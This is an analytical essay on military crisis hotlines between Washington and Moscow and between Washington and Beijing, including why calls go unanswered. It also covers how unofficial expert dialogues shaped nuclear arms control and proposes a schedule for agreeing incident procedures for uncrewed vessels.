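Israel attacked Egypt on the morning of 5 June 1967. About six hours later, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the hotline's first message in a real crisis. He and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages over the next six days. One of the most useful came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. American carrier aircraft took off to investigate, and Johnson told Kosygin why, so that Soviet commanders nearby would not think the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing in Syria. Johnson moved warships closer to the Syrian coast, and the fighting ended that day.

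In the war of October 1973, the hotline played a smaller part. Leonid Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon used it on 23 October to argue about a collapsing ceasefire. The next evening, Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might send troops to Egypt on its own, though it never did. The Soviet ambassador read this message, the most dangerous of the war, to Henry Kissinger over the telephone. That night, American officials put their forces around the world on higher alert and did not tell Moscow through either the hotline or the ambassador.

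The two governments therefore kept talking while they threatened each other, but this did not prevent a nuclear alert. Freeman and McFarland write in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) that Washington and Moscow used the line dozens of times. They quote US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. He was then proposing improvements to the line, so he had a reason to praise it.

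Comparing these wars with the Chinese cases makes the Soviet Union look a little better than it should, because other countries had started the fighting in 1967 and 1973 and neither superpower had just harmed the other. But Moscow also replied when it was itself accused. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter sent a protest over the hotline, and Brezhnev answered the next day.

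### Calls to Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in April 1998. American defence officials proposed a military line in the early 2000s, and the two sides settled on the Defense Telephone Link in February 2008. They added video in 2015. U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) gives the purpose as to "improve and normalize" the exchange of information in military crises. Freeman and McFarland describe what happened when Americans tried to use these and other channels:

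| Event | Attempt at contact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Bill Clinton called Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days |
| Collision of two military aircraft, 2001 | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | It did not answer for 12 hours |
| Chinese seizure of an American underwater drone, 2016 | An American crew radioed the Chinese ship | The ship acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
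| Chinese fear of an American attack, autumn 2020 | General Mark Milley, the top US officer, used the defence link | His counterpart spoke to him |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach their counterparts | They could not |
| US shootdown of a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | Austin tried to call on the defence link | Beijing refused |

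The list comes from American accounts, and refused calls get more attention than routine ones. Even so, only one of the six attempts led to a prompt conversation.

After Pelosi's visit, Beijing also cancelled three exchanges listed by Sun (2024) in *U.S.-China Mil-Mil Dialogue*: calls between the commanders of regional forces, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks between senior defence officials, and the maritime safety meetings. For the next sixteen months, the two militaries had little direct contact except through routine channels like the defence attachés in their embassies. Some later reports say that Beijing suspended "the hotline" as well. But Sun does not list it, and Austin tried to use it six months later, so the line evidently still existed and Beijing chose not to answer it.

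At their summit in Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts. The two countries' top military officers spoke by video on 21 December, and the policy talks resumed at the Pentagon on 8 January 2024. *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) describes these steps as carrying out the leaders' decision. The maritime talks resumed in April, and the defence ministers met in Singapore on 31 May.

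The calls between regional commanders took longer. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, its commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, spoke to the general who leads China's Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea, in September 2024, ten months after the summit. Paparo did not meet the head of the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for operations around Taiwan, until a conference in Canada in late summer 2026.

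### Silence as a penalty, and silence while Beijing decides

A government can punish another by refusing to talk. This takes no ships or money, and the other side notices immediately. Beijing has given openly political reasons for refusing. It announced the cancellations of August 2022 as a response to Pelosi's visit, and in February 2023 its defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The penalty is stronger when the other government badly wants to talk, and Sun reports that restoring military contacts was a top priority for the Biden administration during much of 2023.

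Beijing took Milley's call in 2020, however, when relations were also very bad, so anger alone cannot explain when it agrees to talk. That year China had expelled American journalists, and the United States had closed the Chinese consulate in Houston. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Chinese leaders welcomed the call because they thought an American attack might be close and wanted to know Washington's intentions. Beijing did not expect a war over the balloon, so refusing to discuss it carried little risk. Fear of war accounts for more of the cases than any other single explanation, although the evidence for it depends heavily on one successful call.

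Beijing said that the balloon was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. By that account, an uncrewed Chinese craft had strayed into another country by accident, and China should have wanted to explain what had happened. It expressed regret in public but would not speak to the Pentagon. If Beijing's account is right, this should worry anyone planning a channel for AI accidents, because a government may be less willing to talk when its own machine has embarrassed it than when it fears the other side's.

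Chinese officials can also be slow to respond because of how their system makes decisions, rather than to punish the other side. Freeman and McFarland argue that in the United States more people down the chain of command can make decisions during a crisis, while the Chinese system mainly passes orders downwards. An officer who speaks to a foreign government on his own could face accusations of foreign influence, so everyone waits until the top leaders have consulted the relevant parts of the party and the state, which can take days.

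Slow decisions could explain the 12 hours of 2001 and the crew of 2016, who could confirm that they had heard the Americans but apparently could not say anything else. The Philippines had a similar experience in August 2023. After Chinese coastguard ships fired water cannon at Philippine boats, officials in Manila said they had tried a maritime hotline for several hours without reaching anyone. But slow decisions cannot account for a silence of sixteen months, and they do not explain February 2023 well either, since the balloon had been in the news for days before the Americans shot it down.

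The Soviet Union was also a hierarchical one-party state whose leaders took major decisions collectively, yet Kosygin wrote within hours. Soviet leaders had decided before the crisis that they wanted to be able to talk during one, and it is not clear that China's leaders have done the same. American officers face some of the same danger as Chinese officers. In 2021, after a book revealed Milley's calls to his Chinese counterpart, Donald Trump suggested that they amounted to treason, so a future American general may want written permission before making similar calls.

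Even without hostile intent, a 12-hour delay would be too long, because the runaway vessel needed only five hours to reach the naval base.

### The Chinese case against crisis channels

Many Chinese officials and scholars think the United States is asking for the wrong thing. Sun, a China specialist at the Stimson Center in Washington, describes the difference as one between crisis management and crisis prevention. American officials assume that encounters will happen and want a way to handle them. Their Chinese counterparts point out that the encounters take place near China's coast, and say the best way to avoid a crisis is for American forces to come less often and stay further away. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said at a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that accidents would not happen if foreign warships and aircraft stayed away from other countries' waters and airspace.

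Freeman and McFarland take their title from a related Chinese argument that a hotline may encourage American commanders to run risks near China because they expect to talk their way out of trouble, just as a driver who feels safe in a seatbelt may drive faster. On this view, an agreed procedure for encounters also makes American patrols look legitimate.

Hu Bo of Peking University, cited by Freeman and McFarland, says that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, while the United States and China are not. The weaker side cannot safely be as open as the stronger one when the two build crisis mechanisms together. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing "prioritizes building its retaliatory capability over reassurance and risk reduction" and keeps a high level of secrecy. Secrecy helps smaller nuclear forces survive.

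The Chinese expert Zhang Tuosheng, cited in CSIS's *Don't Blink*, does not share this scepticism. He argues that the lack of crisis management frameworks makes crises harder to prevent and control, and raises the risk of military conflict. If he is right, work on managing crises does not come at the expense of preventing them.

American officials reply by citing the law of the sea. They argue that if US forces withdrew from open waters whenever another country made their presence dangerous, any coastal state could close the sea by flying recklessly. They also doubt that good political relations can replace a working telephone, because accidents happen even between countries that are getting on well. Freeman and McFarland use an example from 1950 to show the danger of not communicating. China sent indirect warnings that it would enter the Korean War if American-led forces crossed the 38th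 parallel. Washington did not ask Beijing whether the warnings were serious, and Chinese troops attacked that autumn.

The preference for prevention fits the Taiwan visit, which Beijing had asked Washington to stop, and the 2001 collision, which involved an American surveillance plane near China. It does not fit the balloon incident, because the intruding aircraft was Chinese, or the embassy bombing in Belgrade, which happened thousands of kilometres from any American patrol off China.

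The seatbelt argument is easier to examine with a little arithmetic:

expected serious clashes = number of patrols × chance of an incident per patrol × chance that an incident escalates

If a channel halves the chance that an incident escalates, the United States would have to double its patrols, or fly them twice as dangerously, before the expected number of clashes returned to its old level. A telephone line is unlikely to change its behaviour that much, since the number of patrols depends mostly on ships, budgets and what Washington wants to observe. The gap in contacts from 2022 to 2023 offers a rough test, because if channels encourage recklessness, closing them should have made the Americans more careful. Sun instead describes some of the most intense encounters between the two forces during that period. She reports that by the autumn of 2023 senior US officials put the risk of military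 escalation within six to twelve months above 50%. Nobody has published a basis for that estimate, and the officials wanted the talks to resume, so it is better evidence that they were alarmed than of how likely escalation was.

The calculation leaves out an important concern for Beijing, which objects to the patrols even when they are perfectly safe. A channel that makes the patrols less dangerous also makes them easier to continue, so Beijing can lose from it even if war becomes less likely. Better communication will not settle the disagreement over who may operate where.

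Hu Bo's argument about unequal power may help explain why Beijing took so long to agree to any channel. It is a weaker explanation of why Chinese officers answered in 2020 and refused in 2023, because the military balance did not shift against China between those years. The argument also implies that Beijing would become more willing to talk as its forces grow.

### Washington has done it too

American governments also break off contact to show displeasure. After the 2001 collision, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld sharply reduced exchanges with the Chinese military and made officials seek approval for each one. CSIS reports that most of the more than 90 channels between the two governments went dormant during Trump's first term. In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon. The next day, the United States shot it down and China refused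 to take Austin's call.

The United States halted military exercises and bilateral meetings with Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. It ended the strategic stability talks, which dealt with nuclear risks and arms control, when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The argument for ending them was that normal talks would have suggested that the invasion changed nothing. Chinese officials could make much the same argument against meeting Austin soon after Pelosi's visit.

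Washington stopped a negotiation but kept a way to report danger. In March 2022, a week into the war, the Pentagon and the Russian defence ministry opened a new line for avoiding accidents near Ukraine, and American officials said the Russians picked up when they tested it. Moscow was less consistent. Its defence minister and top general declined American calls for almost three months that spring, even though Russian leaders had answered for decades during the Cold War.

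### The fourth meeting of the working group

Contacts between the American and Chinese militaries had improved by the summer of 2026. Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said in July that communication was "stronger than it has been in years", Robson reported in Stars and Stripes. At the same event, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, named four red lines for Washington: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. If Washington crossed any of them, China could suspend military contacts again.

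The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras of the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's international cooperation office led the delegations, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The two sides agreed that practical ways to communicate were important. They discussed additional channels and how to pass messages quickly, but announced no new arrangement.

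Sources disagree about how often this group has met. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls the November session its first meeting. So does Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*, which says the group grew out of the presidents' understanding of September 2026. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* reports that China's defence ministry called the November session the fourth.

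The ministry is right. South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* described a meeting of the group in October 2020, with officers from both countries' joint staffs and regional commands. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of War welcomed plans to convene it again by the end of the year. Defense One's *US military needs to talk to China on space, cyber issues* (2024) indicates that it met, since a Pentagon official listed the group's discussions among that year's talks. The remaining meeting probably took place in 2025, which would also explain why the Pentagon now calls the series annual. The error in the UA.News report may have come from a detail further down, where it says the November session was the first since an announcement on 26 September.

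After Xi's visit to Washington, the Chinese and American militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Diário de Notícias notes that the American statements after the summit did not mention the memorandum.

In mid-November the South China Morning Post reported that the negotiations were moving slowly. According to Kommersant's Russian-language summary of the report, China proposed the memorandum and is keen to conclude it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about what it should cover. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reports that three unnamed sources described the split, and that one said the Americans differed over how far to take cooperation with China. None of the three US bodies has confirmed this.

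The United States and China could disagree about how much the memorandum should cover. An unnamed Chinese analyst told the newspaper that the working group is too junior and that existing arrangements deal only with tactical incidents, such as ships or aircraft coming too close. They would be of little use in a crisis over Taiwan, Korea or nuclear weapons. A broad memorandum could fill that gap, but the word "prevention" in its title may worry some American officials, who could expect Beijing to cite it whenever a US ship approaches the Chinese coast. A narrow text about telephones would avoid that problem but would not cover the most important crises.

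The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not announce that they had signed the memorandum. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) concludes that the trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking. As of early December, neither government had said that the memorandum was ready.

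For years the United States asked for crisis channels and China hesitated, but China now seems more eager. Freeman and McFarland advise against reading too much into such interest. They find that China often negotiates about crisis communication after a period of tension because the negotiations help to repair relations, and then doesn't use the resulting channels in the next crisis. A signed memorandum would therefore be weak evidence that China will answer when a crisis comes.

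### What might keep a channel open

Regular test calls are the easiest way to keep a crisis channel in use. The 1963 hotline relied on them, and the American-Russian line of 2022 showed that two hostile militaries can still make them. Frequent calls keep staff in practice. They also give junior officers standing permission to pick up, which matters in a system where officers are reluctant to speak without orders. But they cannot make a government willing to talk. North and South Korea made daily calls until April 2023, when the North stopped answering. The South at least learned within hours that the line was dead, rather than during an emergency.

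There is better evidence for keeping channels at several levels. When Beijing cancelled the senior military meetings in 2022, the attachés stayed. After the balloon incident, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, privately in Vienna and Malta. CSIS credits those talks with preparing the Woodside summit, which reopened the military channels. Freeman and McFarland give the older example of the quiet, regular talks that American and Chinese representatives held from the 1950s until 1971, although Washington did not recognise the government in Beijing. The meetings were reportedly often little more than shouting matches, but historians credit them with reducing the risk of war at several points.

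The number of channels matters less than whether one decision can close them all. More than 90 US-China channels did not survive Trump's first term intact. A backup channel is useful if a different ministry runs it, it attracts little publicity and there is a separate reason to continue it. Freeman and McFarland suggest that the United States also appoint a nonpartisan coordinator for China, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on when presidents change. A new president could still dismiss the coordinator, and the idea is untested.

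Swaine (2024), in *Avoiding the Abyss*, proposes a two-tier structure for crisis prevention and management, an agreed crisis manual, and a "non-conversation channel". The channel resembles an idea from the risk expert Christian Ruhl, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, for a text line that lets the recipient confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying. A lower-level officer could then reassure the sender without committing anyone. The Chinese crew of 2016 did roughly this by radio, which shows that people who are not allowed to reply can sometimes still acknowledge a message, but also that an acknowledgment achieves little when nothing follows it.

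Contact by default goes further. It would require duty officers to speak within an hour of any event on a list drawn up by the two governments, such as a collision, a death or the loss of an armed drone. Only refusing the call would then require a political decision. The US-China record is discouraging. The 2015 mechanism was meant to make such notification normal, but its text apparently left Beijing free to decline, and Austin's call in 2023 went unanswered.

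India and Pakistan provide stronger evidence for routine contact. Their directors of military operations have a hotline that their staffs use every week, whatever the state of relations. On 10 May 2025, after four days of missile and drone attacks, the Pakistani director called his Indian counterpart and they agreed to stop firing. The hotline was not the only cause of the ceasefire, since American diplomats and others had also pressed both governments to end the fighting, but the officers did not have to negotiate whether to speak. The two countries have also exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, including in years when they were close to war.

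A promise never to suspend contact has the weakest case behind it, despite its appeal. Beijing would give up a penalty it finds useful, Washington would have to make the same promise, and either could break it and suffer only embarrassment. The Woodside understanding was a promise to resume contact, and one of the commanders' calls it covered still took ten months to happen. Taking away a mild punishment could also lead a government to choose a harsher one, although China did not treat the two as alternatives in August 2022, when it both cancelled talks and fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan.

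The governments could make a narrower promise. Each would remain free to cancel visits, policy talks and exercises, but would agree to keep accepting messages about accidents and immediate danger to life. The United States behaved much like this towards Russia in 2022. The planned memorandum could include this promise, and it should specify which officer may answer at night without seeking approval. It could also state that taking a call implies nothing about who was entitled to be in the area, so China could agree without accepting American patrols.

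Multilateral systems might discourage states from going silent, because a state that leaves a shared network to punish one member also loses contact with the rest. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has proposed CATALINK, a secure message network for several nuclear powers, but no government has used it in a crisis. The closest real case is from February 2022, when Russia failed to answer Ukraine under the Vienna Document and all the other members could see it. Such publicity may embarrass a government that wants to look cooperative, but it has little effect on one that has already decided to invade. It could even backfire when a government is silent because it is ashamed of an accident, since that government may be more willing to admit a fault to one duty officer than to a whole network.

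## Connecting the formats so that results reach governments and armed forces

Many of the ideas for keeping a crisis channel open come from scholars and former officials, who have no authority to put them into practice. Someone has to take such an idea to a ministry, where an official has to want it. Researchers use the term *transfer* for the passing of ideas, drafts or contacts from unofficial talks into government policy.

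Ideas from unofficial dialogues become policy less often than organisers hope. *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (Kaye, 2005) describes three stages in the unofficial security dialogues of the Middle East and South Asia. Participants first learn about arms control and each other's fears. They then adapt the ideas to their own region and win support for them at home. Finally, officials turn the ideas into policy. Kaye found that few dialogues reached the last stage and most mainly influenced the people who attended.

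### How an idea gets from a meeting to a ministry

The results of unofficial talks usually reach governments through former officials who still have friends there. South-East Asia has formal institutions for briefing officials about such talks. Kaye found none in the Middle East or South Asia, where participants relied on personal contacts or wrote articles. One Jordanian told her that he had briefed up to fifty officials, but briefing many people matters less than having one official whose job is to act on a proposal.

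The official who would draft a rule about ships works on the staff that writes captains' instructions. A national security adviser can approve such a rule but will not draft it. In Washington, whoever takes the proposal from the dialogue to the government would start with the Pentagon's China policy office and the navy staff. In Beijing, the military's international cooperation office handles foreign contacts, but naval headquarters would have to issue the order, so Chinese participants need a route to both.

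The proposal should fit on two pages. It should name the problem, give wording both groups of experts could accept, and list who would have to do what. It should also report the strongest objection from each side, because officials who discover it later will stop trusting the people who left it out. If the two governments already have a memorandum on the subject, the proposal should follow its layout so a lawyer can see at once what would change.

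Kaye calls an official who takes up an idea and has the power to make it policy a "mentor". Mentors act when the idea helps them at home as well as abroad. A case from the end of the Cold War shows how much the benefit at home matters. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes a workshop in Washington in October 1991 on what to do with surplus warheads. Thomas Neff, a physicist who had written a book about uranium markets, approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, and suggested diluting the uranium from the warheads and selling it as fuel for power stations.

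Neff soon published the idea in The New York Times, and officials in the Clinton administration and a Republican senator, Pete Domenici, took it up. Between 1993 and 2013, the deal turned 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, into about half the fuel that American reactors used. The sales brought in roughly $17 billion. Neff needed no intermediary to reach Mikhailov's government, because Mikhailov, the deputy minister, was in the room. The same idea would probably have failed ten years earlier, but Mikhailov soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy, his country badly needed money, and there was a danger that desperate nuclear workers would sell uranium on the black market.

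The same network of scientists also did careful work that governments did not use. An American-Soviet study group proposed a way to verify, without intrusive inspections, that a country had dismantled its warheads. Congress ordered the Department of Energy to study the question. The department did not rebut the group's approach, but doubted the value of counting dismantled warheads when nobody knew how many the Soviet Union had. A member of the group then showed that trace elements in a reactor's graphite reveal how much plutonium the reactor has made. An American national laboratory confirmed that the method is accurate, but no arms control agreement uses it yet.

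After ministries accept a proposal about military behaviour, the armed forces still have to put it into practice. A navy, for example, has to turn the text into an instruction, put it in the duty room and train people to use it. Organisers could test this by asking whether a duty officer can find the instruction at three in the morning.

### What officials add, and how they send questions to experts

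The workshop where Neff met Mikhailov was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track 2. Besides the deputy minister, a young Soviet foreign ministry official, Sergei Kortunov, took part and helped organise the series. Serving officials know their ministry's current instructions and which colleague is likely to object, whereas a former official's knowledge goes out of date within a year or two. Serving officials are most useful once there is a text to mark up, because their presence can inhibit the experts before then.

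Official observers listen without taking part, so they cannot improve a draft in this way. But they write their own reports in their ministry's usual format, and their colleagues are more likely to trust these reports than an outsider's summary.

Input from governments to unofficial dialogues matters as much. The Dartmouth Conference, a series of American-Soviet meetings that the magazine editor Norman Cousins started in 1960, did not explicitly aim to influence policy at first. By 1969 it did, and its conferences came to include meetings with officials. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig suggested points for the American participants to emphasise. In 1986 Georgy Arbatov, who had been in the Soviet delegation at the Reykjavik summit, gave the conference's arms control group copies of the proposals that Moscow had made there, so the experts could discuss their governments' actual disagreement.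 One participant in Soviet-American talks describes a less formal link in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, saying he used to see Henry Kissinger in his office before going to Moscow.

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957. In January 1960, Joseph Rotblat, one of the organisers, proposed a meeting in Geneva to resolve technical disagreements in the official nuclear test talks. *The Paradox of State Strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites letters from the Soviet archives showing that, three weeks later, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a colleague proposed to the Communist Party's Central Committee that it send a delegation. The party's Secretariat considered the proposal on 23 February. Soviet scientists therefore needed political approval even for an unofficial trip. This limited what they could say, but it also meant that the leadership knew about the meeting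 and might want to hear the results.

Officials' objections can also give scientists a question to research. American negotiators rejected limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, saying that nobody could tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without intrusive inspection. Soviet and American scientists took up the problem, and in July 1989, with Gorbachev's backing, they borrowed a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea for a day. A neutron detector on a helicopter picked up the warhead of a missile on the ship from up to 70 metres away. Negotiators could still object for other reasons, but it was harder to claim that detection was impossible.

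### The nuclear record

Researchers most often cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, as a success for unofficial talks. In the early 1960s, American scientists came to believe that such defences endangered both the United States and the Soviet Union. Either could overwhelm the other's defences by building more missiles, which would speed up the arms race. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then face only a weakened counterattack.

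This argument was unfamiliar to most of the Soviet scientists at Pugwash. The head of their delegation seems to have rejected it in January 1964, but two Americans who knew him noticed that he was more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists. He and his colleagues had access to Soviet leaders, who agreed in 1968 to negotiate on missile defence.

Scholars differ over what was decisive in bringing arms control ideas to the Soviet Union. Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, argues that the process began in Washington, where American experts developed the theory among themselves and the US government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, after which it spread to the Soviet Union. A 1996 paper from HSFK, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, gives more credit to direct contact, claiming that Pugwash and a smaller American-Soviet study group,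 named after the Harvard scientist Paul Doty, brought about a "radical change" in Moscow's position on missile defence. The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different priorities for organisers. If Adler is right, each delegation's most important audience is its own government, and a participant without influence at home is of little use even if she persuades the other delegations.

The US National Academy of Sciences created its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980. The committee began talks with Soviet scientists in 1981 and with Chinese scientists in 1988. Several American members had advised their government on nuclear weapons, so they could explain what officials worried about. Von Hippel and colleagues write that the discussions helped the Soviet physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who co-wrote the article with them. When President Reagan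 announced his plan for missile defence in space in 1983, Sagdeev led studies that advised Moscow not to copy it and to develop cheaper countermeasures instead. The talks with China produced a bilingual glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008, but there is much less public evidence that those talks changed Chinese policy.

The 1986 agreement on seismic stations is the clearest example of a private group doing what its government would not. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan refused, partly because of doubts about verification, so American officials had no reason to negotiate over instruments for monitoring a joint halt.

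That October, Velikhov, by then a close adviser to Gorbachev, raised the subject with the American physicist Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he said the Soviet Union would let a foreign group put seismometers around its main test site. In the account by von Hippel and colleagues, he proposed a nongovernmental laboratory and said that "we do not need anyone's permission". He later sought permission anyway. In May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, the physicist Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) proposed joint stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov consulted his colleagues and the government over a weekend, then signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind.

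The preparations show how many people a transfer involves. Jonathan Berger of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography recruited American seismologists, and Mikhail Gokhberg of the Soviet Academy recruited Soviet ones. Gokhberg also ran the project day to day, because Velikhov was too busy. DeWind used his contacts in the Reagan administration to speed up permission to ship the equipment. The Americans arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations. The purpose was to show that seismic monitoring could verify a ban on all but very small tests, according to the introduction to Hughes's interview with Cochran in *Prequel to Megatons to Megawatts*.

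In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to suspend tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Supporters needed six more years to win over the Senate, whereas one well-placed scientist in Moscow had obtained approval in a weekend. A law of October 1992 halted American tests and required the government to start negotiating a complete ban.

This contrast fits Evangelista's argument about how a country's political system affects outsiders' influence. He finds that an international network of disarmament supporters had considerable success influencing Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence in the 1980s. After 1989, as Soviet politics opened up, its members could campaign more freely but had more trouble getting their policies carried out. A centralised government is hard to reach, but it can act quickly once someone persuades its leaders. If China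 works in a similar way today, one Chinese participant with direct access to the leadership may influence policy more than a dozen who publish articles.

### Would the governments have acted anyway?

The main objection to these histories is that powerful states changed course for their own reasons and the experts took the credit. According to the publisher's summary of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, many observers consider the activists' influence negligible and credit the Reagan administration alone with ending the Cold War. On that view, Gorbachev wanted arms control because his country could not afford to compete. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, dismisses this view as conservative mythology and finds Evangelista's case strong. But Abrams helped found one of the groups the book praises, and von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran also write about their own achievements.

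A claim of influence is more credible when a known person took a specific proposal to an official who had not already adopted it, and when other pressures would not have led to the same result. The uranium deal is the strongest case by this standard. Economic need explains why Russia wanted money, but not why it got the money by selling diluted uranium from warheads.

The seismic stations partly meet this standard. The unofficial group clearly gained access to a secret region of Kazakhstan while the two governments were not negotiating over it. But the stations cannot have caused Gorbachev's halt to testing, which began nine months before the agreement. Earlier contacts with scientists may have contributed to the halt, though that is harder to prove. The eventual end of American testing had other causes too, including the collapse of the Soviet Union.

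The missile defence treaty is an intermediate case. Contact with Americans probably changed Soviet scientists' minds, since they had few other chances to discuss the subject. But Moscow's own defences were working poorly, and by the late 1960s the United States was planning a system that Soviet leaders had good reason to stop. Those leaders might have signed a similar treaty without Pugwash, perhaps later or with looser limits.

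In other regions, too, results seem to have depended on both luck and preparation. Kaye credits an India-Bangladesh dialogue with helping to settle a dispute over Ganges water, largely because participants later took office. One became India's foreign minister and then prime minister, and another became finance minister of Bangladesh. A Jordanian told her that his joint study with an Israeli influenced the security section of their countries' peace treaty. She has no independent confirmation of this, and her sources say such direct influence is rare.

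Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar and former official, led a project in the 1990s on a security system for the Middle East. An Egyptian participant told Kaye that its report had a major impact on regional thinking, but no such system followed. In his 2015 book *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Jones advises organisers to plan for transfer from the start. He also writes that participants close to a government can deliver a message more easily but find it harder to question its policy.

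### Did experts produce the 2024 statement on nuclear use?

Before Biden and Xi met in Lima, the experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Brookings announced this and said the two teams had worked discreetly, partly to help their governments gain the confidence to discuss such questions directly. The experts clearly hoped to influence policy, and both teams had government contacts who could pass on their views.

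The wording is weak evidence that the experts' text influenced the Lima statement. The American, British and French commitment of 2022 covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, while the Lima statement and the experts' text cover only the decision itself. Chinese officials may have preferred this narrower version. But negotiators often shorten a sentence when the other side objects, so they could have arrived at the same wording without drawing on the experts' text.

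Washington already held this position, so the open question is why Beijing accepted it. Jake Sullivan's remarks on the accord, as the Los Angeles Times printed them, did not mention unofficial talks. This is only weak evidence against the experts' influence, since a former national security adviser has little reason to credit a think tank. No Chinese official appears to have explained the decision in public.

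Influence may even have run from Beijing to the dialogue. Tsinghua's experts work closely with their government and may have agreed to the sentence because they knew officials would accept it. In that case, the dialogue would have given Americans useful information about what Beijing was ready to sign without changing Beijing's position.

The most plausible contribution is modest. After years of discussion, the Chinese experts could have told their ministry what Americans meant by the sentence and that it contained no trap. An internal briefing note or a Chinese official's memoir could confirm this. The published record so far shows that the experts agreed on the idea before the presidents did, but not that the presidents got it from them.

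### An 18-month sequence for uncrewed vessels

If the United States and China wanted a shared procedure for incidents with uncrewed vessels, covering who warns whom, how quickly and in what form, they could begin work in January 2027 and finish in June 2028. This schedule would fit the usual spring and November meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement and leave seven months before a new American president takes office.

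| Months | What the format does | Product | Handover | Sign that it has stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Track 1: defence officials on both sides agree a question for the experts | One page, with a deadline | A named official on each side gives it to that side's host | Nobody will put a name to the question |
| 3–5 | Track 2: experts work through the case of a runaway vessel | A draft notice, with disagreements marked | Hosts send the engineers a list of factual questions | The second meeting is still about principles |
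| 5–8 | Technical consultation: engineers try the notice on a civilian boat | Measured delays and errors, with the method | Engineers explain the results to experts and naval officers | The delegations cannot agree which boat to use |
| 9–10 | Track 1.5: officials, officers and lawyers mark up the draft | A clean draft and a list of objections | Each official takes both home | Officials promise to study the draft but change nothing |
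| 11 | Military-to-military: the maritime working group agrees to a trial | Dates, duty offices and telephone numbers | Delegations brief their duty offices | The subject moves to next year's agenda |
| 12–15 | Military-to-military: duty officers exchange practice notices | Time logs and a corrected form | The working group sends both to the ministries | Officers answer only during office hours |
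| 16–18 | Track 1: ministries approve an annex and navies issue orders | The annex and fleet instructions | Fleet commanders train crews and duty officers | The annex has to wait for an unrelated agreement |

Starting unofficial talks with questions from defence officials makes those officials more likely to read the answers. But one purpose of the talks is to think ahead of officials, so the experts should remain free to reply that a question is the wrong one.

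Work has to pass back and forth between the formats because technical tests raise questions that engineers cannot settle. Suppose the draft sets a 30-minute deadline for the first notice, counted from the loss of command, and engineers test it by cutting the radio link to a civilian survey boat at random times in 60 trials. In six of them, the controller takes more than 30 minutes to notice. Even if the duty office then sent the notice instantly, it would miss the deadline one time in ten. The engineers can report this figure and suggest an automatic alarm, but officers and officials at the Track 1.5 meeting have to decide whether one late notice in ten is acceptable, or whether the clock should start when the controller notices.

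Sending practice notices would reveal other problems. A form that takes four minutes to fill in at a conference table may take twenty on a night shift, and the receiving officer may have no authority to wake anyone. The navies should record these delays and send difficult questions back to the engineers or the experts before the ministries approve a final text.

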